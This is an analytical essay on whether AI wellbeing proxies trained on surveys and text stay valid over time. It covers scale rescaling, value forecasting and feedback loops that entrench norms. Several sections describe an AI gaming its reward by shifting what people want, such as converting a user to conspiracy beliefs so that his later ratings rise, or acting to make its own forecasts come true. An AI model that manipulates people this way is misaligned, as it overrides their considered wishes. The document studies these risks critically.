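### Asking people about their past

Prati and Senik set the treadmill aside and ask what rescaling alone would imply. They let the scale both slide and stretch:

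*r* = (*h* − *k*)/*d*

The number *k* is how far the worst possible life has risen, and *d* is how much the distance between the worst and best possible lives has grown. A feeling that people used to rate 8 is now rated 6 if both ends of the scale rise by 2 points, or 7.3 if the worst possible life stays the same and the distance grows by a tenth.

Researchers have estimated changes in how people use a wellbeing scale by asking them about the past. In 1959, Americans placed their lives at 6.58 on average, on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. In 1964, pollsters asked a new sample where they had stood five years earlier, and the average was 5.92. If people remember how they felt but rate it by their current standards, the 0.66-point gap measures how much stricter those standards became.

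Prati and Senik chained such gaps together across 19 American surveys from 1959 to 2008. The average answer rose by only 0.7 points while income per person almost tripled, and the rises came when the data switched from one series of surveys to another. The corrected rise is much larger. If the bottom of the scale stayed fixed and the top moved up, the average American at the end of the period would score 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If the whole scale shifted up instead, it moved by 5.57 points, and satisfaction roughly doubled.

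The same gaps would appear if people remembered the past as worse than it was. To measure this bias, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall their earlier ratings. The recalled scores were 0.12 points too low, and the researchers assume that the bias is the same after five years. A slide of 5.57 points over nine five-year steps is about 0.62 points a step, so a memory bias of 0.74 instead of 0.12 would eliminate it. The increase remained when they tried biases of up to 0.6.

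They support the assumption with an experiment in which 557 people in Britain recalled their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both years. But recalling income isn't much like recalling contentment. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Prati and Senik compared current and recalled satisfaction for more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Because this bias depends on how people feel when they are asked, it may not stay constant for fifty years.

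The correction can also point downwards. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, and the correction turns this into a substantial fall. Similarly, during the Covid pandemic, average life satisfaction in 75% of countries was no lower in 2020 than in the three years before, while anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. Rescaling explains both cases, but so does the tendency of unhappy people to exaggerate a decline.

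Evidence from a New Zealand lottery that decided which applicants could immigrate avoids some of these problems. Prati and Senik cite a study in which the winners' real incomes rose a great deal and the winners judged that they stood higher than before they moved, yet they didn't report higher wellbeing than the losers. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. Chance decided who moved, so temperament can't explain the result, though the treadmill still could.

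*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) tests for stretching without relying on people's memories. If the scale has stretched, an event that affects people as much as ever should change their answers by less. Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German survey that followed the same people between 1991 and 2022. He measured how much reported life satisfaction changed in the year after a new relationship, moving in with a partner, a separation, the death of a spouse or the loss of a job. The average effect shrank by about 35%. If stretching caused all of that, each point on the scale now covers about 1.5 times (1/0.65) as much satisfaction as it did in the early 1990s.

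The events may also affect people less than they once did. A separation probably carries less stigma than it did in 1991, and unemployment is easier to bear where it is common. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each situation was in the person's region, which accounts for some of this. No adjustment can account for all of it, because the effect on answers would weaken in the same way whether people used the rating scale differently or suffered less.

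Other estimates of rescaling are much lower. Harrison reports that earlier studies comparing memories with old answers suggest it affects about one respondent in ten. Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, also corrected for changes in how people use the scale. Harrison says most of the estimated effects of people's circumstances stayed the same size after this correction, even under strong assumptions.

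Kaiser's result suggests that the weights are fairly safe for an AI to use when comparing two policies at one point in time. It gives little support for comparing levels across time, because rescaling distorts that comparison. An AI would rely on such a comparison to judge whether forty years of its own policies had helped. Asking people about their past in every wave would at least show when the two kinds of evidence disagree. Gallup dropped the question about the past from its world survey in 2009 and restored it in 2023.

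### When the words change

The words in a question can also change meaning over time. *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (Oishi, Graham and colleagues, 2013) traces the word "happiness" through two centuries of American English. Early editions of Webster's dictionary, starting with one from 1850, all define it partly as luck or good fortune, but the 1961 edition marks that sense as archaic.

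In presidents' State of the Union addresses, the change came earlier. James Madison spoke in 1812 of "the happy condition of our country", meaning that food was easy to come by and wages were high. Two coders read every use of "happy" and "happiness" in the addresses from 1790 to 2010, and found that the sense of "fortunate" became rare after about 1920. In American books, "happy nation" appeared 2.8 times as often as "happy person" before 1920, but afterwards "happy person" appeared more than five times as often as "happy nation".

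Oishi and colleagues suggest that as Americans grew richer, they felt more in control of their lives and stopped thinking of happiness as luck. This is plausible but hard to test, because income per person rose so steadily that its correlation with the calendar year is 0.99. Anything else that rose steadily over the same period would fit about as well.

Dictionaries from 24 of 30 countries still include the older sense of happiness as luck or fortune. People in countries with luck-based definitions tend to report less happiness (a correlation of −0.41). Part of that difference may come from the word's meaning, since it is harder to claim rare good luck than a good mood.

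The American change came too early to affect most survey data, because regular polling on life satisfaction began decades after 1920. It matters more for language models, which are trained on Madison's writing as well as recent posts. A model that doesn't account for the date of a text may treat a statement about wages as a statement about feelings.

Word lists used to measure wellbeing can become outdated as slang changes. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey answers from 1,208 American counties. Counties whose tweets used words from a popular list of positive terms more often tended to report lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive words counted, and people in poorer counties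 used them more. Removing them changed the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

Models trained on the survey answers to learn which words go with satisfaction did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. They picked up words such as "taxes" and "mortgages", which sound gloomy but are more common in prosperous places. Relying on such links also ties the models to the period their data came from. If young people in poor counties start complaining about taxes, or stop writing "lol", the old weights will be wrong. Jaidka and colleagues expect such links to change as internet language evolves.

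### Freezing a model and waiting

A researcher can test directly how well a proxy lasts by training it on the early waves of a long-running survey, then applying it unchanged to people who answered decades later. The researcher would also train a new model on some of the later respondents and test both models on the rest. Because the test group is the same, the difference in accuracy measures how much is lost by using the older model.

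To find out what kind of error an old model makes, a researcher could check whether adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying every prediction by one number, closes most of the gap between predictions and answers. If so, the model's weights are still right relative to one another. If not, the relative weights have changed. In the invented country, a model frozen in 1960 predicts 9 and 11 for the two groups of 2010, who answer 6 and 8. It puts everyone in the right order, but its R-squared is −8, far worse than predicting the average for everyone. Subtracting 3 from each prediction makes them all exact.

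The frozen model could get a poor result and still be right about wellbeing. In the invented country, its predictions of 9 and 11 are the true levels of wellbeing, measured in 1960 points, while a retrained model that predicts 6 and 8 has learned the stricter marking.

A search found no studies that had run this test on a national life-satisfaction survey. Oparina and colleagues measured accuracy for Germany, Britain and the United States on held-out respondents from the same surveys used to train the models, so their figures don't show whether a model stays accurate in later years.

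Jaidka and colleagues came closest to testing whether a proxy holds in a later period. They trained models on Twitter language from 2012 and 2013 and used them to predict wellbeing in 373 counties in 2015 and 2016, with "only a small reduction in performance". That is encouraging, but three years is a short time, and prosperous counties mostly stay prosperous. An index of income and education correlates with a county's life satisfaction at 0.59, so a model that had only learned to recognise rich places would still have done well. Correlations also ignore levels, so the result would have been the same if every county's satisfaction had fallen by a point.

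*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested language models on five Twitter tasks, using posts from a different period than the training data. The models consistently got worse at identifying names and detecting hate speech, but not significantly worse at judging whether a post was positive or negative, which is the task most like scoring wellbeing. Names and insults go out of date quickly, while the meaning of a phrase like "I'm miserable" changes little from year to year. Further training on text from the later period didn't help the models adapt.

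Predicting how a particular person's life will turn out is a different and harder problem. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used past data on the American families from the Fragile Families Challenge to predict hundreds of later outcomes, with thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, this complex procedure was typically little better than a simple one. An AI that planned decades ahead would have to predict people's circumstances before it could score them, so its prediction errors would add to any fault in the proxy.

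### Cases with no precedent

Old data may also lack the information needed to judge a new situation. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. He then considers Terri Schiavo, an American woman who could breathe but had lost much of her brain, which had been replaced by fluid. Her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to keep her alive. Yudkowsky argues that the AI could not learn from any number of Greek pictures whether ending her life support would be murder.

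In ancient Greece, breathing and the capacity for thought nearly always ended within minutes of each other, so people labelling the pictures would not have had to decide which of them made someone alive in the morally relevant sense. Their labels therefore would not show which one mattered. The molecular smiley faces posed the same problem, except that here the unusual case arose historically, without an AI searching for it.

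Pictures are an unusually poor record of what the Greeks thought. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates praises the healer Asclepius for refusing to prolong the lives of people whose bodies were thoroughly diseased, while the Hippocratic oath forbids doctors to give anyone a deadly drug. A model trained on Greek writing would find considerations relevant to Schiavo's case, but they conflict. Schiavo's family had those arguments and the medical facts, and they still disagreed. So the argument is weaker against models that learn from text, but past judgements still don't settle the case.

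Much longer lives would raise the same difficulty for a wellbeing proxy. Suppose medicine let people live in good health for 800 years, but a survey model had learned from people who nearly all died before 100. If the model assumes that satisfaction rises by 0.02 points a year after age 50, it adds 9 points to a 500-year-old's score. A model built from decision trees, like the most accurate ones Oparina and colleagues tried, gives the same person the score of someone in their nineties, because it has no data to distinguish between older ages. The two models could be equally accurate for everyone alive today.

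The labels also don't settle what to count. One person who lives for 800 years at 8 out of 10 has 6,400 point-years of life satisfaction, and so do ten people who each live for 80 years at the same level. A proxy that adds up points rates the two cases equally. Some people would value the long life more, because it leaves room for projects that take centuries. Others would value it less, because the later centuries would repeat the earlier ones, or because someone who has forgotten their first 300 years has in effect been replaced by another person. No survey respondent has faced this choice, so their answers can't show which view an AI should take.

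One argument that a proxy will hold later is that the deepest human needs hardly change. Hunger, pain, loneliness and the death of a child were bad for ancient Greeks and are bad for people now, and evolution is too slow to alter this in a few centuries. The online essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* bases a proposal for AI on this idea. It defines human values by the mental mechanisms that people evolved for living together, and argues that evolutionary theory can explain what people value, why they value it, and when their intuitions are likely to mislead them. The theory would then give an AI a more stable basis for learning values than the opinions of one decade.

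This is a good reason to expect part of any sensible proxy to last. A filter trained in 2026 to flag starvation, injury and isolation should still work in 2126, unless people have changed their biology. But the essay also says that evolved intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering. They clearly rank people surviving above an AI killing everyone, for example, but leave many other outcomes unranked. They offer little guidance on subjects far from the conditions in which people evolved, and that guidance is hard to predict.

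A numerical score ranks every pair of outcomes. If evolved needs rank outcome A above both B and C but don't rank B against C, a proxy will still score both, and an AI that maximises the score will act on any difference. Life support and 800-year lives are both examples of this problem.

Evolved desires are also an imperfect guide to wellbeing, even when they are clear. The essay gives the example of the taste for sugar, which can now lead to diabetes. Rivalry over status may be just as deeply rooted, and satisfying one person's desire for status usually frustrates someone else's. Someone would have to decide which evolved desires belong in the stable core, and that decision can't be derived from evolutionary theory, which the essay uses only to describe and explain human intuitions.

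### Forecasting what people will value

Another way to keep a proxy up to date is to predict how people's values will change. The General Social Survey has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972, so forecasters have a long record to learn from. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained language models on 3,110 of its opinion items, answered by 68,846 people. One use they tried was estimating how people would have answered a question in years when it wasn't asked. When later surveys show how opinion changed, this is easier than forecasting.

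In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) chose 16 questions on subjects such as same-sex relations, abortion, the death penalty and trust in other people. For each one, he gave a language model the percentages from earlier years and asked it to predict a later figure. He compared its predictions with those of simple methods, including one that just repeats the last known value.

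In a test that used data up to 2010 to predict 2024, the language model was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the last value. It predicted the direction of change correctly 94% of the time. But the model was trained on text from as late as September 2021, so that text may have described most of the period it was predicting.

A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the real figure was 55%. Its error of 14 points was twice the error from predicting no change since 2021. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 40% to 50% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

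A miss on one question is weak evidence against the method, especially because the survey had moved from face-to-face interviews to the web, which can change how people answer sensitive questions. Ghenis treats the fall as probably a short-term fluctuation in a long upward trend. He thinks it matters more what people would value if they had plenty of money, good information and time to reflect, and he notes that 67% of the richest quarter of respondents gave the accepting answer, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter.

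That move makes the forecast much harder to check. The prediction for 2024 could be tested, and it failed, but no survey will ever sample a population that is rich, well informed and fully reflective. The income gap also has the same weakness as the marriage gap in life satisfaction. Richer Americans differ in education and in where they live, so making everyone rich might not give everyone the opinions of today's rich. The questions are also mostly about politics and morality, and a developer couldn't use an accurate forecast of views on the death penalty to work out how much weight people will give to health or autonomy in their own lives.

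Even a perfect forecast would leave open what an AI should do. Suppose a model correctly predicts that by 2060 hardly anyone will mind constant surveillance. People might have learned from experience that it does them no harm, or they might simply have got used to it, like Sen's contented labourer. An AI that adopted the predicted value would treat these futures as the same, and if it began installing cameras now, it would help make its prediction come true. Ghenis accepts the distinction and wants forecasts to inform democratic debate without overriding what people currently want. For example, a developer could use a forecast that views on privacy are about to shift to decide which questions to put to people again first.

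## How a wellbeing proxy could entrench present norms and biases

An AI that installs cameras because it expects people to stop minding them helps to make its own forecast come true. A wellbeing proxy could have a similar effect on the norms people already hold. The argument has four premises:

1. The labels reflect the norms of the people who supplied them.
2. A proxy trained on those labels reproduces the norms.
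3. An AI that acts on the proxy changes society to fit them.
4. The changed society supplies the labels for the next proxy.

If all of this is true, norms that were common when the first labels were collected could outlast the reasons people had for them.

A wellbeing proxy could affect present norms and biases in three ways. It could copy a bias, for example by undervaluing women's careers because its raters did. This requires only biased labels and a model that fits them accurately. An AI that pursues the proxy could also slow change, if its policies mean that people take thirty years to drop a norm they would otherwise have dropped in ten. The most serious outcome is value lock-in, where a norm persists even after most people would have had good reason to reject it, and becomes hard to correct. Lock-in requires the whole loop to operate strongly enough to resist outside pressure for change.

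### Whose norms the labels carry

Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair of video clips only if at least eight of nine workers agreed on which was more pleasant. Suppose 80% of potential raters prefer clip A. The chance that at least eight of nine choose A is

9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.44

so the filter keeps about 44% of such pairs. The chance that at least eight choose B is about 0.00002, so the majority's choice wins in nearly every pair that survives.

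| Raters who prefer the more popular clip | Pairs the filter keeps | Kept labels that favour the less popular clip |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | Practically none |
| 80% | 44% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 60% | 7% | 1 in 20 |

The filter removes most of the questions on which people are closely divided, and the minority's answers on the rest. It also makes the majority's preference look stronger. In a model trained on rankings, the gap between two scores reflects how predictable the ranking is. With every rater's answer included, the best-fitting gap for an 80–20 split is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. After filtering, it is log(23,000), or about 10. Real models don't fit their data that closely, but filtering still tends to widen the gap, and an AI that added up such gaps would overvalue what the majority likes.

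Researchers have a good reason to filter for agreement, since some disagreement comes from careless clicking. Agreement isn't evidence of bias either, because nearly everyone prefers a calm beach to a car crash. Filtering does harm when the dissenting 20% have something in common. If most raters enjoy a clip of fireworks and the others are veterans who find it frightening, fireworks will count as pleasant in the data.

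The instructions can favour the majority too. Hendrycks and colleagues asked the ETHICS workers to judge as a typical American would, so a worker who hated barbecues was still supposed to rank one highly. Mazeika and colleagues asked workers which clip other workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own taste if they were unsure. If 95% of workers correctly guess what the majority likes, an 80–20 split in taste becomes a 95–5 split in answers, and the filter keeps 93% of the pairs instead of 44%. The researchers also dropped workers who seemed to be choosing at random, which might have excluded people with unusual tastes. Most of the 400 or so workers were in the United States, and the researchers discourage using the data in deployed systems.

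Life-satisfaction surveys avoid these problems because people report on their own lives and nobody discards the unusual answers. Norms still affect the labels, because they affect how people's lives go. If employers refuse to hire disabled people, disabled people will probably report lower satisfaction, and a proxy will learn that disability goes with a worse life. That association will be accurate for the present, but the proxy will have no way to identify employers as part of the cause. When people have adapted to unfair treatment, they report that they are content, so their answers don't reveal it.

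A proxy can also exaggerate the norms in its data. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that language models over-represent the views of Western, liberal and educated people, and that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like those of real populations. So the first two premises are well supported, but a proxy may reproduce a narrower set of norms than those of the society it came from.

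### Predictions that change what they predict

The house price estimates published by Zillow, an American property website, affect what the houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which developers optimise a model and its use then shifts the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) maintains that this happens whenever a prediction is about people. That claim is too strong for predictions that nobody hears about or acts on, but it fairly describes an AI that runs policy on a wellbeing score.

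The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the activity it describes. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes, as long as a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, 2023). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but also that they are often undesirable.

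An invented country shows how a prediction can be both accurate and undesirable. People there who live alone rate their lives one point lower than people who live with others, only because their neighbours pity them and leave them out. An AI that plans housing learns this gap and builds fewer homes for one person. Living alone becomes more expensive and more isolating. If *n* is the gap that would exist without the AI, and *k* is how much its policies add for each point of gap it has learned, then

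next gap = *n* + *k* × learned gap

If *n* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and a developer retrains the proxy after every round of building, the gap grows from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settles at 2. The proxy's prediction then matches the survey result, so the proxy would pass an accuracy test even though the AI has caused half of the gap.

Now suppose the prejudice disappears, so that *n* falls to 0. In the last row of the table, the loop is stronger and the gap happens to be 2 when the prejudice ends.

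| | Gap when the prejudice ends | One round later | Five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy trained once and frozen, *k* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proxy retrained every round, *k* = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Proxy retrained every round, *k* = 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

With a weak loop and regular retraining, the AI slows the change but doesn't stop it. The frozen proxy preserves part of the gap for as long as anyone uses it. When *k* is above 1, the gap keeps growing after its original cause has gone, and retraining doesn't help. The gap is then locked in, at least until people can't make living alone any worse or someone takes the AI out of the loop.

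The loop can also work in reverse. Forecasts of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the roads predicted to be busy. If the AI responded to the low scores by building good small flats and places to meet, *k* would be negative, and at −0.5 the gap would shrink to about 0.67. The third premise therefore depends on whether an AI improves the lives of people in a low-scoring situation or reduces the number of people in it. An AI that maximises the total score will do whichever raises it more for the same money.

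### Rewards an AI can influence

The housing AI changes people's surroundings, but an AI could also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions to cover this. In the standard model, the AI maximises the sum of a fixed reward R. In the extended model, the reward is R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their beliefs, preferences and mood. Because the AI's actions can change θ, the instruction to maximise the reward is incomplete unless someone specifies which version of the person judges the outcome.

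The main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first time it shows him conspiracy content, he rates this at −100. But the content converts him, and he rates every later showing at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so converting him is the best plan over three or more steps.

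Fixing the reward at the start removes that incentive but can commit the AI to preferences the person later abandons. Suppose a developer learns Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist and then freezes them as the AI's reward. If Bob later changes his mind, the AI will try to convert him back, because its reward still reflects his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

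Retraining might not help Bob, because if the developer asks him again while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one. An AI using a wellbeing proxy could cause the same problem on a larger scale by encouraging a way of life that people then endorse because they have come to know little else.

These are toy examples with numbers chosen to make a point. They show what an ideal optimiser would do if it could reliably influence people, not how much influence real systems have. But they still refute the idea that an AI can't be manipulative as long as it gives people what they say they want.

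### Testing the lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that chatbots and their users can drive each other towards confident false beliefs. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. The users treat the reply as independent support, become more confident, and pass that confidence on to the next version of the chatbot, so users and chatbots both end up counting the same evidence many times.

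In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make noisy measurements of their own and also listen to the AI, which has combined everyone's beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

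the group is certain not to settle on the truth, however many measurements it makes. Below 1, it is certain to get there. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if both weights are just above 0.1.

Having many millions of users, as real chatbots do, can make this condition easy to meet, but the result depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If it gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), treating the whole crowd as no better informed than one typical member, the left-hand side reduces to λ₂. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less when the group is larger. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems don't learn from people, could also counter lock-in.

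The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 agents played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion taken from a debating forum on Reddit, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised the agents' opinions, and the agents consulted it and updated their own. Opinions were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and on all four topics they converged near one end. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The set-up made convergence likely, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The agents also shared whatever leanings the model had.

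The third test used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

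Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The test also measures what people write about, not what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may have started using it for work. The study gives a clear account of how lock-in could happen and some weak signs of narrowing, but no example of a belief that people could no longer correct.

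### When a proxy would challenge prevailing norms

The entrenchment argument is incomplete because wellbeing data can be evidence against present norms as well as a record of them. In the 1973 General Social Survey, few Americans accepted same-sex relations, and an AI trained on that opinion would have discouraged such relationships. If it had been trained on gay people's ratings of their own lives, it might have found that relationships made them happier and that being arrested or fired made them miserable.

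In a poll about morality, everyone votes on how a minority should live, whereas in a wellbeing survey the members of that minority report on their own lives. When the answers are averaged, a large effect on a few people can outweigh a small effect on many. Suppose that 5% of a population is gay, that legalising their relationships would raise their life satisfaction by 1 point, and that the 80% of the population who disapprove would each lose 0.02 points. Average life satisfaction would rise by 0.05 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.034 points, even though the majority would have voted against the change.

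The majority's disapproval still counts in the sum. If each disapproving person lost 0.07 points instead of 0.02, the score would favour keeping the ban. No ordinary survey could reliably tell these two figures apart. A developer could leave out unhappiness that comes only from disapproving of how others live, but that is a moral decision the developer would have to make independently of the proxy.

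A proxy is likely to be less conservative than moral opinion when the people affected rate their own lives, feel safe enough to answer honestly and haven't adapted to their treatment. The survey must also record who belongs to the affected group, or the model can't learn how their wellbeing differs. The group's treatment has to vary within the data too. If every gay person surveyed faces the same laws, the model can't separate the effect of the laws from the effect of being gay. Proxies trained on outsiders' ratings of written scenarios meet few of these conditions, since the raters may never have lived anything like the lives they rate.

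Human institutions also entrench norms. Laws, schools and religions have preserved slavery and the subordination of women for centuries, so it is fairer to compare an AI with these institutions than with a society that corrects itself easily. The proxy has one advantage over them, since a developer can replace its labels in months, while customs may take generations to change. But institutions differ from place to place, and reformers have often pointed to places where people already lived differently. If one proxy guided policy everywhere, reformers would have fewer such examples. An AI could also notice and undo departures from a norm much faster than a church or a court.

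### Relabelling, and keeping disagreement in the labels

Developers can try to remedy this by collecting new labels on a fixed schedule, but they also need some labels from places where the AI has not acted. In the invented country, regular relabelling let the gap fade once the prejudice had gone, provided that *k* was below 1. While the prejudice lasted, however, relabelling widened the gap from 1.5 to 2, because each survey measured a country that the AI had already changed. If the gap is 1 in places where the AI has not acted and 2 elsewhere, the AI's policies are the likely cause of the difference. This comparison becomes less reliable as people move between the two, and people in places where the AI doesn't act miss out on whatever good it does.

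Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose actions change people's preferences. Five of these objectives correspond roughly to ways of updating a wellbeing proxy.

| Whose judgement counts | How a developer might apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People as they were at the start | Train the proxy once and freeze it | Later changes of mind don't count |
| People as they are at each moment | Relabel continually | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
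| People looking back at the end | Ask for one verdict afterwards | The AI only has to win people over by then |
| People as they would have been without the AI | Collect labels where the AI hasn't acted | People's judgement can't improve with the AI's help |
| Every version of the person | Act only if all of them prefer it to doing nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that all eight objectives it compares either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The paper is still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of which preferences should count.

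Another remedy is to keep people's disagreements in the data. Alongside their filtered rankings, Mazeika and colleagues published a larger dataset that records the distribution of emotions that about 13 people reported for each clip. They reasoned that individual reactions vary but the overall distribution still depends on the clip. A wellbeing proxy could likewise learn that 80% of people would enjoy something and 20% would hate it.

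Thirteen raters will miss a minority of about 20% only about 5% of the time, but they will miss a minority of 2% about 77% of the time, so developers would have to seek out small groups deliberately. Recording disagreement also makes no difference if the AI must choose one option for everyone and tries to please as many people as possible, because it will pick the majority's favourite either way. A record of disagreement is useful when the AI can offer different things to different people, or when a rule stops it from badly harming any group.

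### Learning from nine centuries of text

Updating a proxy keeps it matched to current norms, which may be badly wrong. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, hope that AI can avoid reinforcing today's mistakes by learning how moral views improve over time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, a small and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model stands in for the people of its time. The large thirteenth-century model's response to a question about God and the king is that the king is accountable to God, while the large twenty-first-century model's response is that it depends on the culture.

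The researchers used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values along 19 dimensions, and set three tasks. In the first, an AI must keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it must predict later values. The third simulates the feedback loop. The AI learns from the model that represents people, and the researchers then train that model on both the AI's answers and the next century's views. They compare the result with what happened historically.

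One approach simply retrains the AI on each century's preferences. Another extrapolates. If *w* records which of two answers people prefer, as +1 or −1, the simplest version continues the trend in a straight line:

*w*(next) = 2*w*(now) − *w*(previous)

Suppose people preferred one answer in the eighteenth century (−1) and the other in the nineteenth (+1). Continuing that trend gives a prediction of +3 for the twentieth, so the training data include that pair of answers three times.

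Extrapolation had no consistent advantage. On the task of anticipating later values, where a perfect score is 45, plain retraining scored highest (31.7) and straight-line extrapolation came second (31.3). On the feedback task, extrapolation along a curve scored 39.0 and the best plain retraining scored 38.6. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. They didn't test an AI that was never updated, so the scores don't show how much updating helps.

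Nearly all the project's text is in English, and its historical models were adapted from Llama 3, a language model already trained on modern text. The researchers accept that these models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. They also want to avoid assuming which changes count as progress, but they give higher scores for similarity to later centuries, which in effect treats later values as better. An AI trained on nineteenth-century text could score higher for anticipating support for eugenics as well as for votes for women. Extending a trend also can't produce a new moral idea, and Qiu and colleagues think new ideas have been a main cause of moral progress. They suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy instead.

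Old books are also a limited source for a wellbeing proxy because they record what people approved of, but seldom how satisfied a labourer or a servant was with life. As with forecasts of modern opinion, the method might predict what people will value without showing whether their lives will go better.

### Many proxies instead of one

Laukkonen and colleagues think no central body can define a good life for everyone without becoming paternalistic, so they want many groups to shape AI systems for their own members. Companies would build broadly acceptable base models, and communities, professions or individuals would add their own values to them. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum might set the norms for the AI agents that work there. Groups could copy and change one another's versions, and members could leave for a different one.

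One technical approach connects a general model to several small ones, each trained on the views of a particular community. Developers can add a community without retraining the general model. A Kenyan wellbeing proxy and a British one could give different weights to income or family, and developers could update each one separately. If one proxy kept reflecting outdated norms, the others would still represent different ways of living.

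Local control can also entrench norms, sometimes more harshly. A teenager whose parents chose the homeschooling package can't easily switch to another, and people in a small community may agree on norms far more strongly than people across a nation do. Laukkonen and colleagues want to favour values that leave room for liberty and disagreement, and they accept that some cultures reject those values. Their proposal is therefore not neutral, and it requires some central rules to protect people from their own communities.

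*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also warns that personalising a chatbot replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, personalisation should still reduce the risk of lock-in if trust stays the same. When one AI serves 100 people, trust weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, but when each person has their own AI, the product of the weights must exceed 1. Trust may change, though, since an AI built to learn from one person will probably give that person's opinions much more weight.

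### Who decides on updates

Every remedy needs someone with the authority to change the score. The company that runs the AI has a conflict of interest, because new labels might show that its product has been making people worse off. Governments have their own interests too, and Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law already requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

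Companies have experimented with asking the public how AI models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, worked with Anthropic to recruit a demographically representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some of its rules for model behaviour where they conflicted with the public's views. It also rejected some proposals as too risky, which may have been sensible but shows that the public's role was advisory and the company kept the final decision. A stronger arrangement for a wellbeing proxy would be to let the score expire on a set date unless an outside body renewed it, so that the old norms would not stay in force by default.

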